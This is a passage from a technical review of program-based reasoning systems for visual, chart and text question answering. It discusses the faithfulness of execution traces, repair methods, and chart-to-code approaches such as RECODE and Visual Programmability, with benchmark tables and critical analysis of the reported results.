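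A failed test doesn't always mean that the program is wrong. The detector might mistake a cushion on the empty sofa for a dog, or the new picture might not match its expected answer. Passing the tests is also weak evidence that the trace is informative, since a one-line program that sent the whole question to a good vision-language model would pass all three. Tests are also harder to write for holistic questions. Most people would agree on whether a dog is on a rug, but it is less obvious how to make a picture that people would agree looks posed or unposed.

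In *PropTest*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2024) use a simpler test that needs no new pictures. A language model writes code to check properties of the answer, such as its data type, format and whether it has the right kind of meaning. For a question about colour, a test could require the answer to be the name of a colour. They report 46.1% on GQA with the language model Llama3-8B, 6.0 points more than ViperGPT, and 59.5% on RefCOCO+ with a version of CodeLlama, a gain of 8.1 points. But "yes" is an acceptable kind of answer to the question about the sofa, so the faulty dog program would pass a test of this sort.

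### Repairing a program from its trace

VDebugger looks for errors in the trace of the original run. In one of its examples, the question is whether some skiers wear jackets of the same colour. The program collected the jacket colours in a list, which held two different values, and then returned "yes". A reader can tell from the trace that the last line is wrong without seeing the photograph.

VDebugger automates this reading with two language models, a critic and a refiner. The critic receives the program and its trace, estimates how likely the program is to be correct, and marks the part that seems wrong. If the estimate is 0.5 or lower, the refiner rewrites only the marked part, the system runs the new program, and the critic checks it again. This repeats for up to three rounds. Both models receive only text, not the image.

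To train them, Wu and colleagues needed pairs of programs that differ in one place. They took a program whose answer matched the label, blanked out a random part, and had CodeLlama fill the gap. They kept the pair if the new program's answer didn't match the label. It usually still did, so they blocked CodeLlama's most likely choice at some of the points where it was uncertain. On TallyQA, a counting dataset, this raised the share of attempts that produced a mismatch from 3.7% to 38.9%. The final set had 47,678 pairs.

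The table compares the vision model alone with ViperGPT's programs before and after repair, using the smallest CodeLlama model. The RefCOCO scores measure the overlap between boxes, and the others are accuracies.

| Dataset | Vision model alone | Programs | Programs after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 44.7 | 43.1 | 46.3 |
| TallyQA | 29.9 | 45.4 | 46.4 |
| NLVRv2 | 55.4 | 59.7 | 61.4 |
| RefCOCO | 55.0 | 56.2 | 58.7 |

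On GQA, the programs scored 1.6 points below the vision model before repair and 1.6 points above it afterward. On TallyQA, they were 15.5 points ahead even before repair, which fits the earlier evidence that code helps most with counting and sorting. Across six datasets, repair added 1.9 points on average, and the largest gain was 3.2. When GPT-3.5 wrote the programs, the gain on NLVRv2 reached 4.9 points.

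These gains are small for a system in which about half of all errors come from the program. Fixing the errors was the bottleneck. The critic judged between 67% and 81% of programs correctly, depending on the dataset, while the refiner repaired between 10% and 57% of the wrong ones. Access to the trace raised the critic's average accuracy from 66.5% to 74.1% but raised the refiner's success rate by only about one point. Two other debugging methods, which used prompting without training, lowered the average score. The repairs also made the system 56% slower, mainly because it had to rerun programs.

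The critic's training examples were also labeled correct or incorrect by their answers. On NLVRv2, 40% of the programs labeled correct had reached the right answer by luck. Some programs labeled incorrect were sound but gave a wrong answer because a module failed. The critic therefore learned to predict wrong answers as much as wrong logic. This can still be useful, because the refiner sometimes gets around a faulty module by calling the vision models in a different way. But the training doesn't teach the critic to reject the dog program when the dog happens to be on the sofa.

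### Modules that don't match their names

A reader who trusts a line such as `find(image, "dog")` assumes that `find` locates dogs. That is reasonable when `find` calls an existing detector trained to locate objects. It was less safe in neural module networks, whose modules typically learned from the final answers alone. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked whether these modules did what their names suggested.

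One of their examples is the statement "All the dogs are black", for a pair of photographs. The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the two numbers:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]),
      count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

The network correctly answered "false", but its `find` module missed one of the dogs because it was doing part of the work meant for `filter`.

Experts drew the boxes that each module should return for 536 examples from NLVR2 (called NLVRv2 in the VisProg paper). The team gave the network the correct programs, so any mismatch with these boxes came from the modules. The team scored the modules by F1, which could reach at most 0.89 because the network had to choose from a fixed set of candidate boxes.

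| Version | Accuracy | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, an end-to-end model | 71.7 | – |
| `count` receives image features | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| `count` only adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Restricted `count`, with two changes to `find` and `filter` | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network had the least meaningful steps. Its `count` module received image features along with the output of `find`, so it could locate objects itself. In one case, `find` returned meaningless probabilities for most boxes, but `count` still returned the correct number, three.

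The last version in the table restricts `count` to the boxes and their probabilities. For this version, the team first trained `find` and `filter` on labelled boxes from GQA. They also hid the rest of the sentence from each module, because in a phrase like "red car" the network's representation of "car" may already contain "red", which leaves `filter` with nothing to do. Together, these changes raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

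Subramanian and colleagues call this property module-wise faithfulness, but their score measures whether the outputs match what a person would expect. Of the five meanings of "interpretable", this is closer to correct steps than to faithful steps. The `count` example also suggests a failure of faithfulness, because the answer seems to have depended on information that the visible boxes did not show.

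Better steps did not always lower accuracy. The team also tested a network for DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, and compared its module outputs with people's annotations on 215 questions. One module could take the answer directly from the passage and skip the reasoning. Removing it brought the other modules' outputs closer to the annotations but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. In another version, training the modules that find numbers and dates on examples of correct outputs greatly improved the steps and raised the answer score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. It also helped with new kinds of question, raising the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when the training questions asked for maximums and the test questions for minimums. On NLVR2, however, the networks with more meaningful steps did not generalize better.

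In ViperGPT, `len` receives only a list, so it can't compensate for a detector that has found the wrong things, but the language model behind `select_answer` can. Similarly, agents that learn only from final answers may call a tool and then ignore its output.

### Turning traces into training data

Visual Program Distillation takes the programs out of the finished system altogether. Hu and colleagues use them only to produce explanations on which to train an end-to-end model. If several of the five candidate programs for a question match the label, their filter keeps the one that the language model scored highest, and if none does, they train on the label alone. The language model PaLM 2 then rewrites the trace as ordinary sentences, following 20 hand-written examples. Finally, the vision-language model PaLI-X learns to produce both the answer and the explanation. For one training example,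 the quantity it minimizes is:

L = ℓ(f(x, q, p), y) + ℓ(f(x, q, s), c)

Here f is the model, x is the image, q is the question, and y is the label. The prompts are p, for a short answer, and s, for an explanation. The rewritten trace is c, and ℓ measures how far the model's output is from its target.

The dog program could pass the filter on a training photograph of a dog on a sofa, because the program's "yes" matches the label. PaLM 2 might then rewrite the program's trace as "There is a dog in the image, so the answer is yes." From this, PaLI-X would learn that the presence of a dog is enough to answer "yes."

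Sampling five programs makes such accidents more likely when there are few possible answers. If all five are wrong and each has an independent one-in-two chance of matching the label, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%. If each has a one-in-ten chance, it is about 41%. The real figures are probably lower, because programs from the same language model tend to share mistakes. Hu and colleagues report that sampling five programs instead of one raised the share of questions with a matching program by 45% on GQA but by only 10% on TallyQA. Some of the increase on GQA, which has many yes-or-no questions, may come from lucky matches.

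The trained model's explanations look like execution traces, but the model doesn't run a program to produce them. When PaLI-X writes that it found three buses, it has not called a detector or counted the results with `len`. The two terms of the formula also use separate prompts, so if a user asks for a short answer, the model writes no steps. An explanation requested afterwards comes from a separate run, which may have reached its answer differently.

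Training on the traces did improve accuracy. The trained PaLI-X scored 64.9% on GQA, compared with 63.3% for a version trained without the explanations, and it was much more accurate than the generated programs on all four datasets where the team compared them. Three people rated each explanation for a sample of 600 questions. They found every step factually correct in 87.2% of the explanations and the reasoning consistent in 97.8%. These figures are about 15 and 10 points higher than those for the version without program traces. Consistency here means that each step follows from the ones before it, so it does not test faithfulness.

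Hu's group also tested whether programs could judge if a meme is hateful, a question that is close to holistic because the answer often depends on how the picture and words combine. The generated program captions the picture, reads the text in it and has PaLM 2 judge the result. Without any training on memes, this program was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 61.4% when the trained PaLI-X answered directly. This is evidence that programs don't always do worse on such questions, although this one is essentially a captioning baseline with a text reader. The program classified one meme correctly even though the caption left out the Black people the meme involved. When the team then trained PaLI-X on 8,500 labelled memes, adding the rewritten traces raised accuracy from 77.6% to 80.8%. With only two possible labels, some of those traces must have come from programs that reached the right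 label by luck, but they evidently did not cancel out the benefit.

### Predicting when a system will be wrong

An explanation that doesn't fully match the computation could still be useful if it helped people notice wrong answers. Researchers have tested this for older kinds of explanation, with mixed results.

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, recruited 280 online workers. Each worker saw one question paired with 100 images, the first 50 of them for practice, and either predicted whether an end-to-end network would answer correctly or guessed its exact answer. Always predicting success would have been right 58.3% of the time. Workers without feedback were right 62.7% of the time, and those told during practice whether the network had been right reached about 75.8%. For exact answers, feedback raised accuracy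 from 21.3% to 51.1%.

The team also showed some workers one of three explanations: a map of the image regions and words that the network weighted most, a Grad-CAM map, which highlights the image regions behind a particular answer, or a chart of the network's confidence in its top five answers. None made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

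Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, got a more favourable result from 90 people who made 10,513 predictions. The explanations included attention maps, boxes around objects, and short descriptions of the relevant parts of the scene. People who saw explanations were better overall at predicting whether the system would answer correctly, but the improvement was significant only when the system was wrong, which is when a warning is most useful. The statistical test seems to have treated every prediction as independent, though each person made more than 100 on average, so the result is less certain than its very small p-value suggests. Some explanations also used human annotations of the photographs, which may have helped participants in ways the network's internal values alone could not.

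The participants also rated how helpful each explanation was. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the system was right, but with worse predictions when it was wrong. Seeing every kind of explanation at once did not lead to better predictions than seeing fewer kinds, and some participants said in interviews that the amount of information was overwhelming.

A test on module networks comes closer to program traces. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Ronghang Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) used computer-generated scenes of simple shapes and showed people the module used at each step, the words it relied on and the image regions it selected. In one task, people rated how clearly they understood the steps, from 1 to 4. In another, they predicted whether the system's answer, which was hidden from them, was right. Exactly half the answers were right,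 so guessing would score 50%. The comparison system, MAC, also works in steps but has no named modules.

| System | Clarity rating | Correct predictions | System's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, trained on expert plans | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Modules, no expert plans | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

People found the network trained on expert plans clearest, but their predictions about it were not reliably better than chance. Ronghang Hu's group suspects that it learned to imitate sensible-looking plans that don't reflect how it solves the problem. Predictions were reliably better than chance only for the network trained without expert plans. They were six points more accurate than predictions about MAC, but judging by the margins of error, there were only about 200 predictions per system, too few to rule out chance as the cause of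 the difference.

A trace from ViperGPT might be more useful than these explanations because it can show a picture of a grey cat next to the claim that the cat is black. The favourable ratings for ENTER and Visual Program Distillation don't show whether such traces are more useful, since the raters judged the reasoning and did not have to predict when the systems would fail.

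## Charts: when the picture cannot be turned into code

Charts are a good test of whether programs fail on holistic questions. A script usually drew the chart, so at least one program describes it exactly. Some questions depend on a few values in that script, such as the heights of two bars, while others depend on the chart's overall shape, such as whether the points in a scatter plot trend up or down.

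Unlike ViperGPT's code, which calls tools, the code here describes the chart. A vision-language model first processes the chart, then writes code that may contain a table of the plotted values or the commands for redrawing the picture. The model then works out the answer largely in prose, using the code as a reference, so the answer doesn't have to follow from the code.

### Charts that suit code

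Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Programmability*, use their title term to mean how well code can represent a chart for answering a particular question. The same chart can score high for one question and low for another. One of their examples is a line chart with a logarithmic scale. Code is suited to counting its data series, but they consider it unreliable for estimating the orange line's value at d = 7. Reading that value by eye is also hard, so a direct answer may not be better.

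To train a model to recognize the difference, the team had people sort chart questions into two groups. The annotators judged whether code would preserve the information needed for the answer, and imagined redrawing the chart with the plotting library Matplotlib. They were told to favour preserving the visual information over forcing the chart into code when in doubt. The paper gives no figure for how often the annotators agreed.

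### Invented values

The paper's example of a chart that doesn't suit code is a scientific figure whose contours and distributions carry the meaning. A contour chart shows lines of equal value, like the height lines on a map. A table needs a number in every cell, including the places between the lines, where the chart gives only a range. The paper shows no wrong answer for this figure, so here is an invented one. Suppose the question is whether a distribution extends further to the left or to the right of its peak, and the model writes:

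```
density = [[0.1, 0.2, 0.1],
           [0.2, 0.9, 0.3],
           [0.1, 0.2, 0.1]]
left   = sum(row[0] for row in density)
right  = sum(row[2] for row in density)
answer = "left" if left > right else "right"
```

The sums are 0.4 and 0.5, so the answer is "right". The arithmetic is correct, but the model guessed the numbers. Swapping the 0.2 and 0.3 in the middle row would reverse the answer. Someone looking at the contours might see at once which side extends further. The code doesn't mark which numbers came from the chart, so the result looks as exact as a sum over labelled bars.

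Tang and colleagues call this numerical hallucination and give an example from CharXiv, a benchmark of charts from scientific papers. The model wrote a table that didn't match the chart, then reasoned consistently from it. It answered 8, but the correct answer was 26. When the researchers ran the code, it drew a chart visibly different from the original.

Their other printed failure has a different cause, although they also attribute it to an invented table. The question was at which value of α two methods differ most in infection level. The model's table implies these differences:

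| α | Optimal control | Game based | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The correct answer is 0.8, which the table also implies, but the model answered 1.2. Its written steps were not faithful, because they describe comparing the plots even though the plotting code would have crashed. The code uses a column that the table doesn't contain. Running one line of Python to subtract the columns would have given the right answer.

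### Training a model to choose

Tang's group trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to begin each response with a marker for either code or direct visual reasoning, and then to continue in that way. They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For each question, the model produced a group of responses, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The score was:

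R = 0.8 r_acc + 0.3 r_decision + 0.15 r_data + 0.05 r_format

The accuracy reward, r_acc, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The decision reward is full when the model uses the method in the annotators' label and answers correctly, partial when it uses that method but answers wrongly, and zero when it uses the other method. The data reward applies only to code and compares the model's table with the true one, mostly by checking whether the values agree within 1%. The last term rewards the required answer format.

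When annotators have labelled a question for direct reasoning, a correct direct answer earns 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 1.15. A correct answer by code, even with a perfect table, earns 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 1.00. The model therefore learns to choose the method the annotators labelled, even where code would have worked.

The model used code selectively only when the team trained it with the decision reward. With only the accuracy and format rewards, it never used code. When the team added the data reward, which the model can earn only by using code, it always used code.

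The team tested the trained models on four benchmarks, including ChartX, which has cleanly structured charts; ChartBench, which requires estimating values that aren't printed on the chart; and ChartQA, which has real-world charts on many topics. All numbers are percentages.

| Strategy after training | ChartX | ChartBench | ChartQA | CharXiv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never code | 61.5 | 52.8 | 86.6 | 43.8 | 61.2 |
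| Always code | 64.0 | 54.0 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 61.7 |
| Model chooses | 65.6 | 54.8 | 86.4 | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| How often it chose code | 76.0 | 66.6 | 98.3 | 10.1 | – |

The model chose code often on ChartX and rarely on CharXiv, as intended, but the gain in accuracy was small. It answered about 60 more of the 6,871 questions correctly than when it always used code. On CharXiv, it scored 0.5 points higher than when it never used code, a difference of about seven questions. A fixed rule that used code on the first three benchmarks and direct reasoning on CharXiv would have averaged 62.1%, so choosing question by question added at most 0.7 points.

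On ChartX, answers were right 85.6% of the time when the table scored above 0.8 for accuracy, and still right 48.4% of the time when it scored below 0.6. Easy charts probably improve both the tables and the answers, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the table itself helps.

In the paper's example of a success, the model was asked how much sea freight grew between January and December. It wrote a table in which sea freight rose from 150,000 to 370,000 kg, and correctly answered 220,000 kg. Air freight rises by the same amount in that table, so the model would have given the same answer if it had mixed up the two series.

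### Drawing the chart again

The case with the answer 8 suggests a check, since anyone who compared the redrawn chart with the original would have noticed the mistake. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *RECODE*, built a system around that comparison. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro writes five programs that try to reproduce the image. The system runs them and keeps the one whose picture is closest to the original:

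C* = argmin_i (1/N) Σ_p (R(C_i)_p − I_p)²

Here R(C_i) is the picture that program C_i draws, I is the original, and the sum covers all N pixel values. Gemini then receives the original and the best program, lists the discrepancies and revises the code. The system again draws five versions and keeps the closest. After two such rounds, Gemini answers the question using both the image and the final code. The drawing code doesn't depend on the question, so it is more like JCEF's captions than a ViperGPT program.

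Shen and colleagues first tested whether code would help if it matched the chart perfectly. They took 200 questions from CharXiv, without saying how they selected them, and had Gemini write code to redraw each chart. They then corrected any answers that no longer matched the redrawn charts. Gemini answered 75% of the questions correctly from the image alone, 93% from the code alone and 94% from both.

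The 18-point gain shows that a model answers better when it has the exact numbers. It can't show what gets lost when a model turns a chart into code, because the researchers changed the answers to fit the code. If Gemini had replaced an irregular cloud of points with a tidy one, the answers would have been changed to match the tidy one. The test set also seems easier than the full benchmark, since Gemini scored 75% on it from images alone, compared with 58% on the full benchmark. The paper says that the image-only test used "the original image". If that means the charts before they were redrawn, some of the changed answers would have been wrong for those charts, and the 75% would be too low.

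The main results don't have this problem, because RECODE had to write its own code for the original charts.

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | RECODE |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 58 | 77 |
| ChartQA | 89.4 | 93.2 |
| Geometry3K, school geometry | 90.8 | 94.2 |

On CharXiv, where people score 80%, RECODE scored 73% before any revision, 76% after one round and 77% after two. Most of the gain came before Gemini revised anything, although by then RECODE had already compared five drawings with the original to choose the closest.

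RECODE also does far more work per question than its baseline, Gemini alone. It draws up to 15 versions of each chart, while Gemini answers once. The paper doesn't test direct answering with similar effort, such as a vote among many attempts. It also doesn't report a score for answering from the code alone on the original charts, which would show how much the code leaves out.

Results on the 200 redrawn charts suggest that writing code accounts for only part of the benefit. One plain attempt at redrawing the chart raised accuracy from 75% to 78%. Drawing the chart part by part and forbidding random numbers raised it to 85%, and a separate step that read all the text in the image raised it to 89%. A model might benefit from that text without any code. Choosing among five drawings and revising twice raised accuracy to 95%.

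### What a matching picture can confirm

Comparing the redrawn chart with the original can reveal a missing bar, a wrong axis or a line in the wrong place. If the code puts a point at 72 instead of 75, the redrawn point is too low, and the next revision can correct it. This is an advantage over the traces in earlier sections, which did not show what a detector had missed.

The pixel score measures errors by the area they cover, but a small error can change the meaning of a chart. In one of RECODE's printed examples, the question is which groups of countries lie entirely within one quadrant of a scatter plot. The final program lists Estonia as Confucian, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as Baltic. These labels are almost certainly swapped, but a few dots of the wrong colour barely affect the score. The answer was still marked correct because all these countries are in the same quadrant. According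 to Gemini's response, it had answered by looking at the image and used the code to verify the result, but its description of the image contained the same swapped groups, so the two checks were not independent.

A chart can also look right while its details are invented. Another example shows the value of several trading accounts over 750 days. The program stores nine points per line, connects them, and adds sine and cosine ripples to make the lines look jagged. These ripples are unrelated to the real daily changes. They didn't affect the answer to the printed question, which was about the steepest rise between days 400 and 600, but they would make the code useless for finding the day with the largest fall.

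Even a perfect match may not reveal the data. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) point out in *What You See Is What You Get* that infinitely many sets of values can produce the same box plot, histogram or contour chart. Similarly, a pie chart shows proportions but not totals. This matters only when the answer depends on information the chart doesn't show.

RECODE's main case study comes close to this. The question was which method's medians lay furthest from a dashed line in a box plot. Without RECODE, Gemini judged the medians too close to distinguish. RECODE's code contained a parameter for each method, from which Gemini calculated the medians and answered correctly. Gemini had estimated these parameters, although Shen and colleagues say that the code reveals them. It may have measured the boxes more carefully while writing the code, or it may have guessed well. Rendering the code is unlikely to show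 which, because the differences between the medians are so hard to see.

Models can avoid inventing some data by writing only quantities that the picture determines. Niu and colleagues trained models to do this, for example by writing the height of each histogram bar instead of the individual measurements behind it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score for recovering histogram values rose from 55.5 to 93.4 on a cleaned-up part of ChartX, but only from 13.9 to 23.1 on the original histograms. Niu and colleagues also had models write contour lines as lines, without inventing values for the space between them. These models recovered the shapes better than models trained to produce a full grid of numbers.

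Code can describe a contour chart if the aim is to draw it, not to recover the data. But the coordinates of every line may be no easier to interpret than the picture. A model asked which way the distribution leans would still have to judge the overall shape.

Replacing the pixel score with a model's judgment doesn't remove every error either. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs*, had GPT-5 check drawings that added lines to geometry diagrams, and kept only those it approved. People who examined a sample of the approved drawings found lines or points well out of place in 9.5% of them and structural errors in another 1%.

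### Whether the charts were the problem

Tang's annotators labelled the training questions by looking at the charts, before seeing whether code would fail. The test benchmarks have no such labels. Tang and colleagues place CharXiv at the low end of programmability because its charts are complex and varied, but they introduced the concept after code had done badly there. The trained model's tendency to avoid code on CharXiv doesn't confirm that placement, because the model was trained with rewards to imitate the annotators. A better test would label the CharXiv questions in advance, then compare code with direct answers for each label.

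The early failure on CharXiv also came partly from the training method. A model trained to imitate code answers for ChartX scored 18.4% on 500 CharXiv questions, while one trained on ChartX with reinforcement learning scored 37.0%. The matching model that never used code scored 39.4%, which is 12 more correct answers than the reinforcement learning model.

The order reversed with a larger model. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored 44.5% on CharXiv when it always used code and 35.9% when it never did. Choosing between the two raised the score to 47.5%. The gap may exaggerate the value of code, because the larger model scored lower without code than the smaller one did. But the gap and RECODE's 19-point gain on the same benchmark are together strong evidence against the idea that these charts can't be turned into useful code. Whether a chart can be usefully turned into code seems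 to depend on the model as well as on the chart and the question.

Better models may also need the code less. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where Outcomes Change*, gave six models geometry problems with the diagram, with code that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to describe it, or both. Unlike in RECODE's first test, nobody adjusted the answers to fit the code. The table shows results for four of the six models.

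| Model | Diagram | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 45.5 | 47.0 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 51.2 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.9 | 46.8 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 89.1 | 93.0 |

Every model did best with both the diagram and the code, but adding code raised InternVL's score by 18.4 points and Gemini's by only 0.7. Code alone beat the diagram alone only for the two weakest models, and by less than two points. Those two had the most to gain from good code but could not write it themselves, scoring 33.4 and 34.6 when they had to rely on their own code without the diagram.

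## Text questions: programs that search for evidence, and what is lost between steps

The evidence for a question about text may be scattered over thousands of documents, so a program usually searches for a few relevant passages at each step. This saves a model from reading everything, but each step can use only the passages its own search returned and the outputs of earlier steps.

### Checking a claim one fact at a time

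Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, introduced ProgramFC, which checks factual claims this way. A language model sees a few examples and then writes a program that splits a new claim into sub-tasks. Each sub-task goes to a specialised function from a shared library. Take the claim "The architect of the Sydney Opera House was born in Copenhagen and won the Pritzker Prize." A program of this kind might be:

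```
architect = question("Who designed the Sydney Opera House?")
fact_1    = verify(f"{architect} was born in Copenhagen.")
fact_2    = verify(f"{architect} won the Pritzker Prize.")
label     = fact_1 and fact_2
```

In this invented example, `question` searches for passages and returns a short answer, and `verify` runs a new search and returns True or False. The last line combines the two results exactly. If the first line returns "Jørn Utzon" and both checks return True, the program supports the claim.

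The claim doesn't mention Utzon, so a search using only its words might miss a page about his birthplace. The program finds the name first and then searches for it. But if the first step returned Peter Hall, the architect who took over after Utzon resigned, both later searches would be about the wrong man and the program would probably reject a true claim. A reader who knows the building's history would see the wrong name in the trace. A False from `verify` is harder to interpret, because it could mean that a passage contradicts the fact or that the search found nothing useful.

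Pan and colleagues report that ProgramFC outperformed seven other fact-checking systems on two datasets, with different amounts of evidence available, and needed little training data. They also say that the explicit programs help people debug. That is plausible for claims like the one above, which joins two separate facts with "and". It is harder to see how a program would help with a claim such as "Critics have gradually come to admire the building", which depends on a trend across many reviews.

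### Pipelines over tables, passages and images

Newer systems apply the same idea to mixed collections by using semantic operators. A language model carries out these database operations, whose conditions are written in ordinary language. A semantic filter might keep every course that "requires a lot of math". A join pairs items from two sources, and an aggregation reduces many items to one result. People normally have to choose and order these operators themselves. *Bridge the Last-Mile Gap to Semantic Analytics* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents NL2Pipe, which builds the sequence of operators from a question.

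Their main example is the question of how often a folk festival takes place in the next largest South Moravian town after Boskovice by population. A table lists Boskovice with 11,622 inhabitants and Kyjov, the next town, with 11,218. A separate passage says that Kyjov's festival takes place every four years. Like Utzon, Kyjov is not named in the question but is needed to connect the sources.

NL2Pipe handles this in three phases. A linker receives the question, the table rows and short previews of the passages and images, and looks for names that connect them, such as Kyjov. A planner then writes the steps in ordinary language, and a code generator turns them into a program for a particular operator library. NL2Pipe's planner, like ENTER's, therefore has some information about the data.

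The simplified code that the paper prints for this question is:

```
filtered = table.sem_filter("population is below Boskovice's 11,622")
joined   = filtered.sem_join(passages, "town name appears in passage")
answer   = joined.sem_agg("how often the festival takes place")
```

This code keeps every town smaller than Boskovice, not just the largest of them. The linker had identified the town as Kyjov, but the program includes neither the name nor the ranking. The answer would be right if the collection held only Kyjov's passages, or if no other town's passage mentioned a festival. If the collection included a second festival, nothing in the program would tell the aggregation step to choose Kyjov's. The full program may be stricter than the printed one, but the example shows how a condition identified in one step can be lost before a later step that depends on it.

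Dong and colleagues tested NL2Pipe with three operator libraries on samples of 300 questions from each of five datasets. GPT-5 mini both built and ran the pipelines. In the simplest baseline, the model writes the whole program in one call from the library's documentation. A second baseline uses a fixed template for each type of question, and a language model fills in the conditions. A third, CodeTree, writes several programs, runs them and tries to repair those that crash. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged equivalent to the correct one, averaged over the five datasets.

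| Method | Palimpzest | LOTUS | Nirvana |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 33.9 | 44.6 | 29.0 |
| Fixed templates | 64.7 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| CodeTree | 40.7 | 59.6 | 44.7 |
| NL2Pipe | 73.3 | 66.2 | 52.1 |

NL2Pipe beat the one-call baseline in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and library. Its largest lead was on HybridQA, which combines tables with passages, where it scored 73.3% with Palimpzest and the baseline scored 10.3%. On HotpotQA, which has only text, NL2Pipe scored 93.3% with the same library and the baseline scored 77.3%.

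Much of this gain probably comes from writing correct code for an unfamiliar library. With Palimpzest, fixed templates alone provided almost four-fifths of the improvement over one call, although their structure can't adapt to a particular question. NL2Pipe's code generator also receives a reference document with working examples for each type of question. Replacing this document with the library's official documentation lowered the score on the dataset MMQA from 63.3% to 25.7%. Removing the linker, which looks at the data before planning, lowered the score there by only 4.6 points. Across two datasets and three libraries, the linker raised the score in five of six cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the other.

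As with ViperGPT, the results depend on how the scoring treats wording. On 100 questions from ManyModalQA, with LOTUS, the coding agent Codex matched the expected answer word for word 15% of the time and NL2Pipe 45%. When the language model graded the answers, the scores were 73% and 72%. Building the pipeline cost less than one cent per question with NL2Pipe and about 26 cents with Codex.

Every method in the comparison writes a pipeline, so we can't tell from the results whether GPT-5 mini would have done better by reading the table and passages directly. This would have been a natural test, since the linker already processes the table and a preview of each passage. The questions in the datasets are also mostly about particular facts or figures. To answer a question about the whole collection, such as how the tone of a company's reports changed over ten years, a pipeline would depend on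 its aggregation step, which is also a call to a language model.

Computers can easily catch some mistakes between steps. In *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026), a language model may only choose operations from a fixed list, and a validator checks that each step's output has the type the next step expects. On 50 data-processing tasks designed around confusing table structures, the system succeeded on 44, while programs written freely by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet succeeded on 20 and 26. But the validator checks a value's type, not whether it contains everything the next step needs. During development, the sorting step had an optional setting for ascending or descending order. When a plan left it out, the output had the right columns in the wrong order and still passed the test. Harikumar then made the setting compulsory, but this only fixes an omission that had already been noticed.

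### Measuring what a step leaves out

Losing information between steps lowers accuracy, but most comparisons between pipelines and single models can't measure by how much, because the pipelines also differ in their tools, prompts and number of model calls. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, kept all of these the same and changed only whether the later steps could still see the original problem.

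Their pipelines consist of three or four calls to one language model, each with its own fixed prompt. The first call reads a mathematics problem and might list the quantities and what is being asked. A later call sets up the arithmetic, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. In the strict version, each call after the first receives only the output of the call before it. In the full version, it also receives the original problem. The team calls the difference in accuracy the decomposition tax:

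tax = accuracy(full) − accuracy(strict)

Suppose the problem is: "Anna has 12 more marbles than Ben, and together they have 40. How many does Ben have?" If the first step is to list the quantities, its output might be "12 marbles, 40 marbles; find Ben's number". That list is accurate, but it omits that 12 is a difference and 40 a total. Given only the list, the next step might subtract 12 from 40 and get 28, when the answer is 14. If it also had the original problem, it could recover the missing relationship.

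Bu and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models on 200 competition problems from MATH-500 and 200 problems from GSM-Hard, a harder version of a set of school word problems. In their main tests, Google's gemma-3-12B had the largest loss of accuracy, on MATH-500. The table shows this model and the three newest in the study, all with the same four-step pipeline.

| Model | Strict | Full | Tax | Single call |
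|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0 | 55.5 | 40.5 | 79.5 |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0 | 82.0 | 37.0 | 86.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 22.5 | 81.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 10.0 | 71.0 |

Showing gemma-3-12B the problem again recovered 40.5 of the 64.5 points it had lost by working in steps, or 63%. The median recovery was also 63% across the cases where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points. The rest of the loss remained even though every step could see everything. Over all its runs on these models and problems, the full version of the four-step pipeline still scored 12.0 points below a single call on average and beat it in only 17 of 104 comparisons.

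With so many models and pipelines, some differences would look significant by chance. Of the 118 tests in the main set, 70 remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false discoveries, and 54 did after the stricter Holm correction. The set includes eight repeat runs, and Bu's group defined it only after about a third of the result files existed. With one run per case and the strictest of their quality rules, 43 of 84 tests remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. That rule excludes the gemma-3-12B result because two of its 200 problems had an empty intermediate output, although two problems can change the tax by at most one point.

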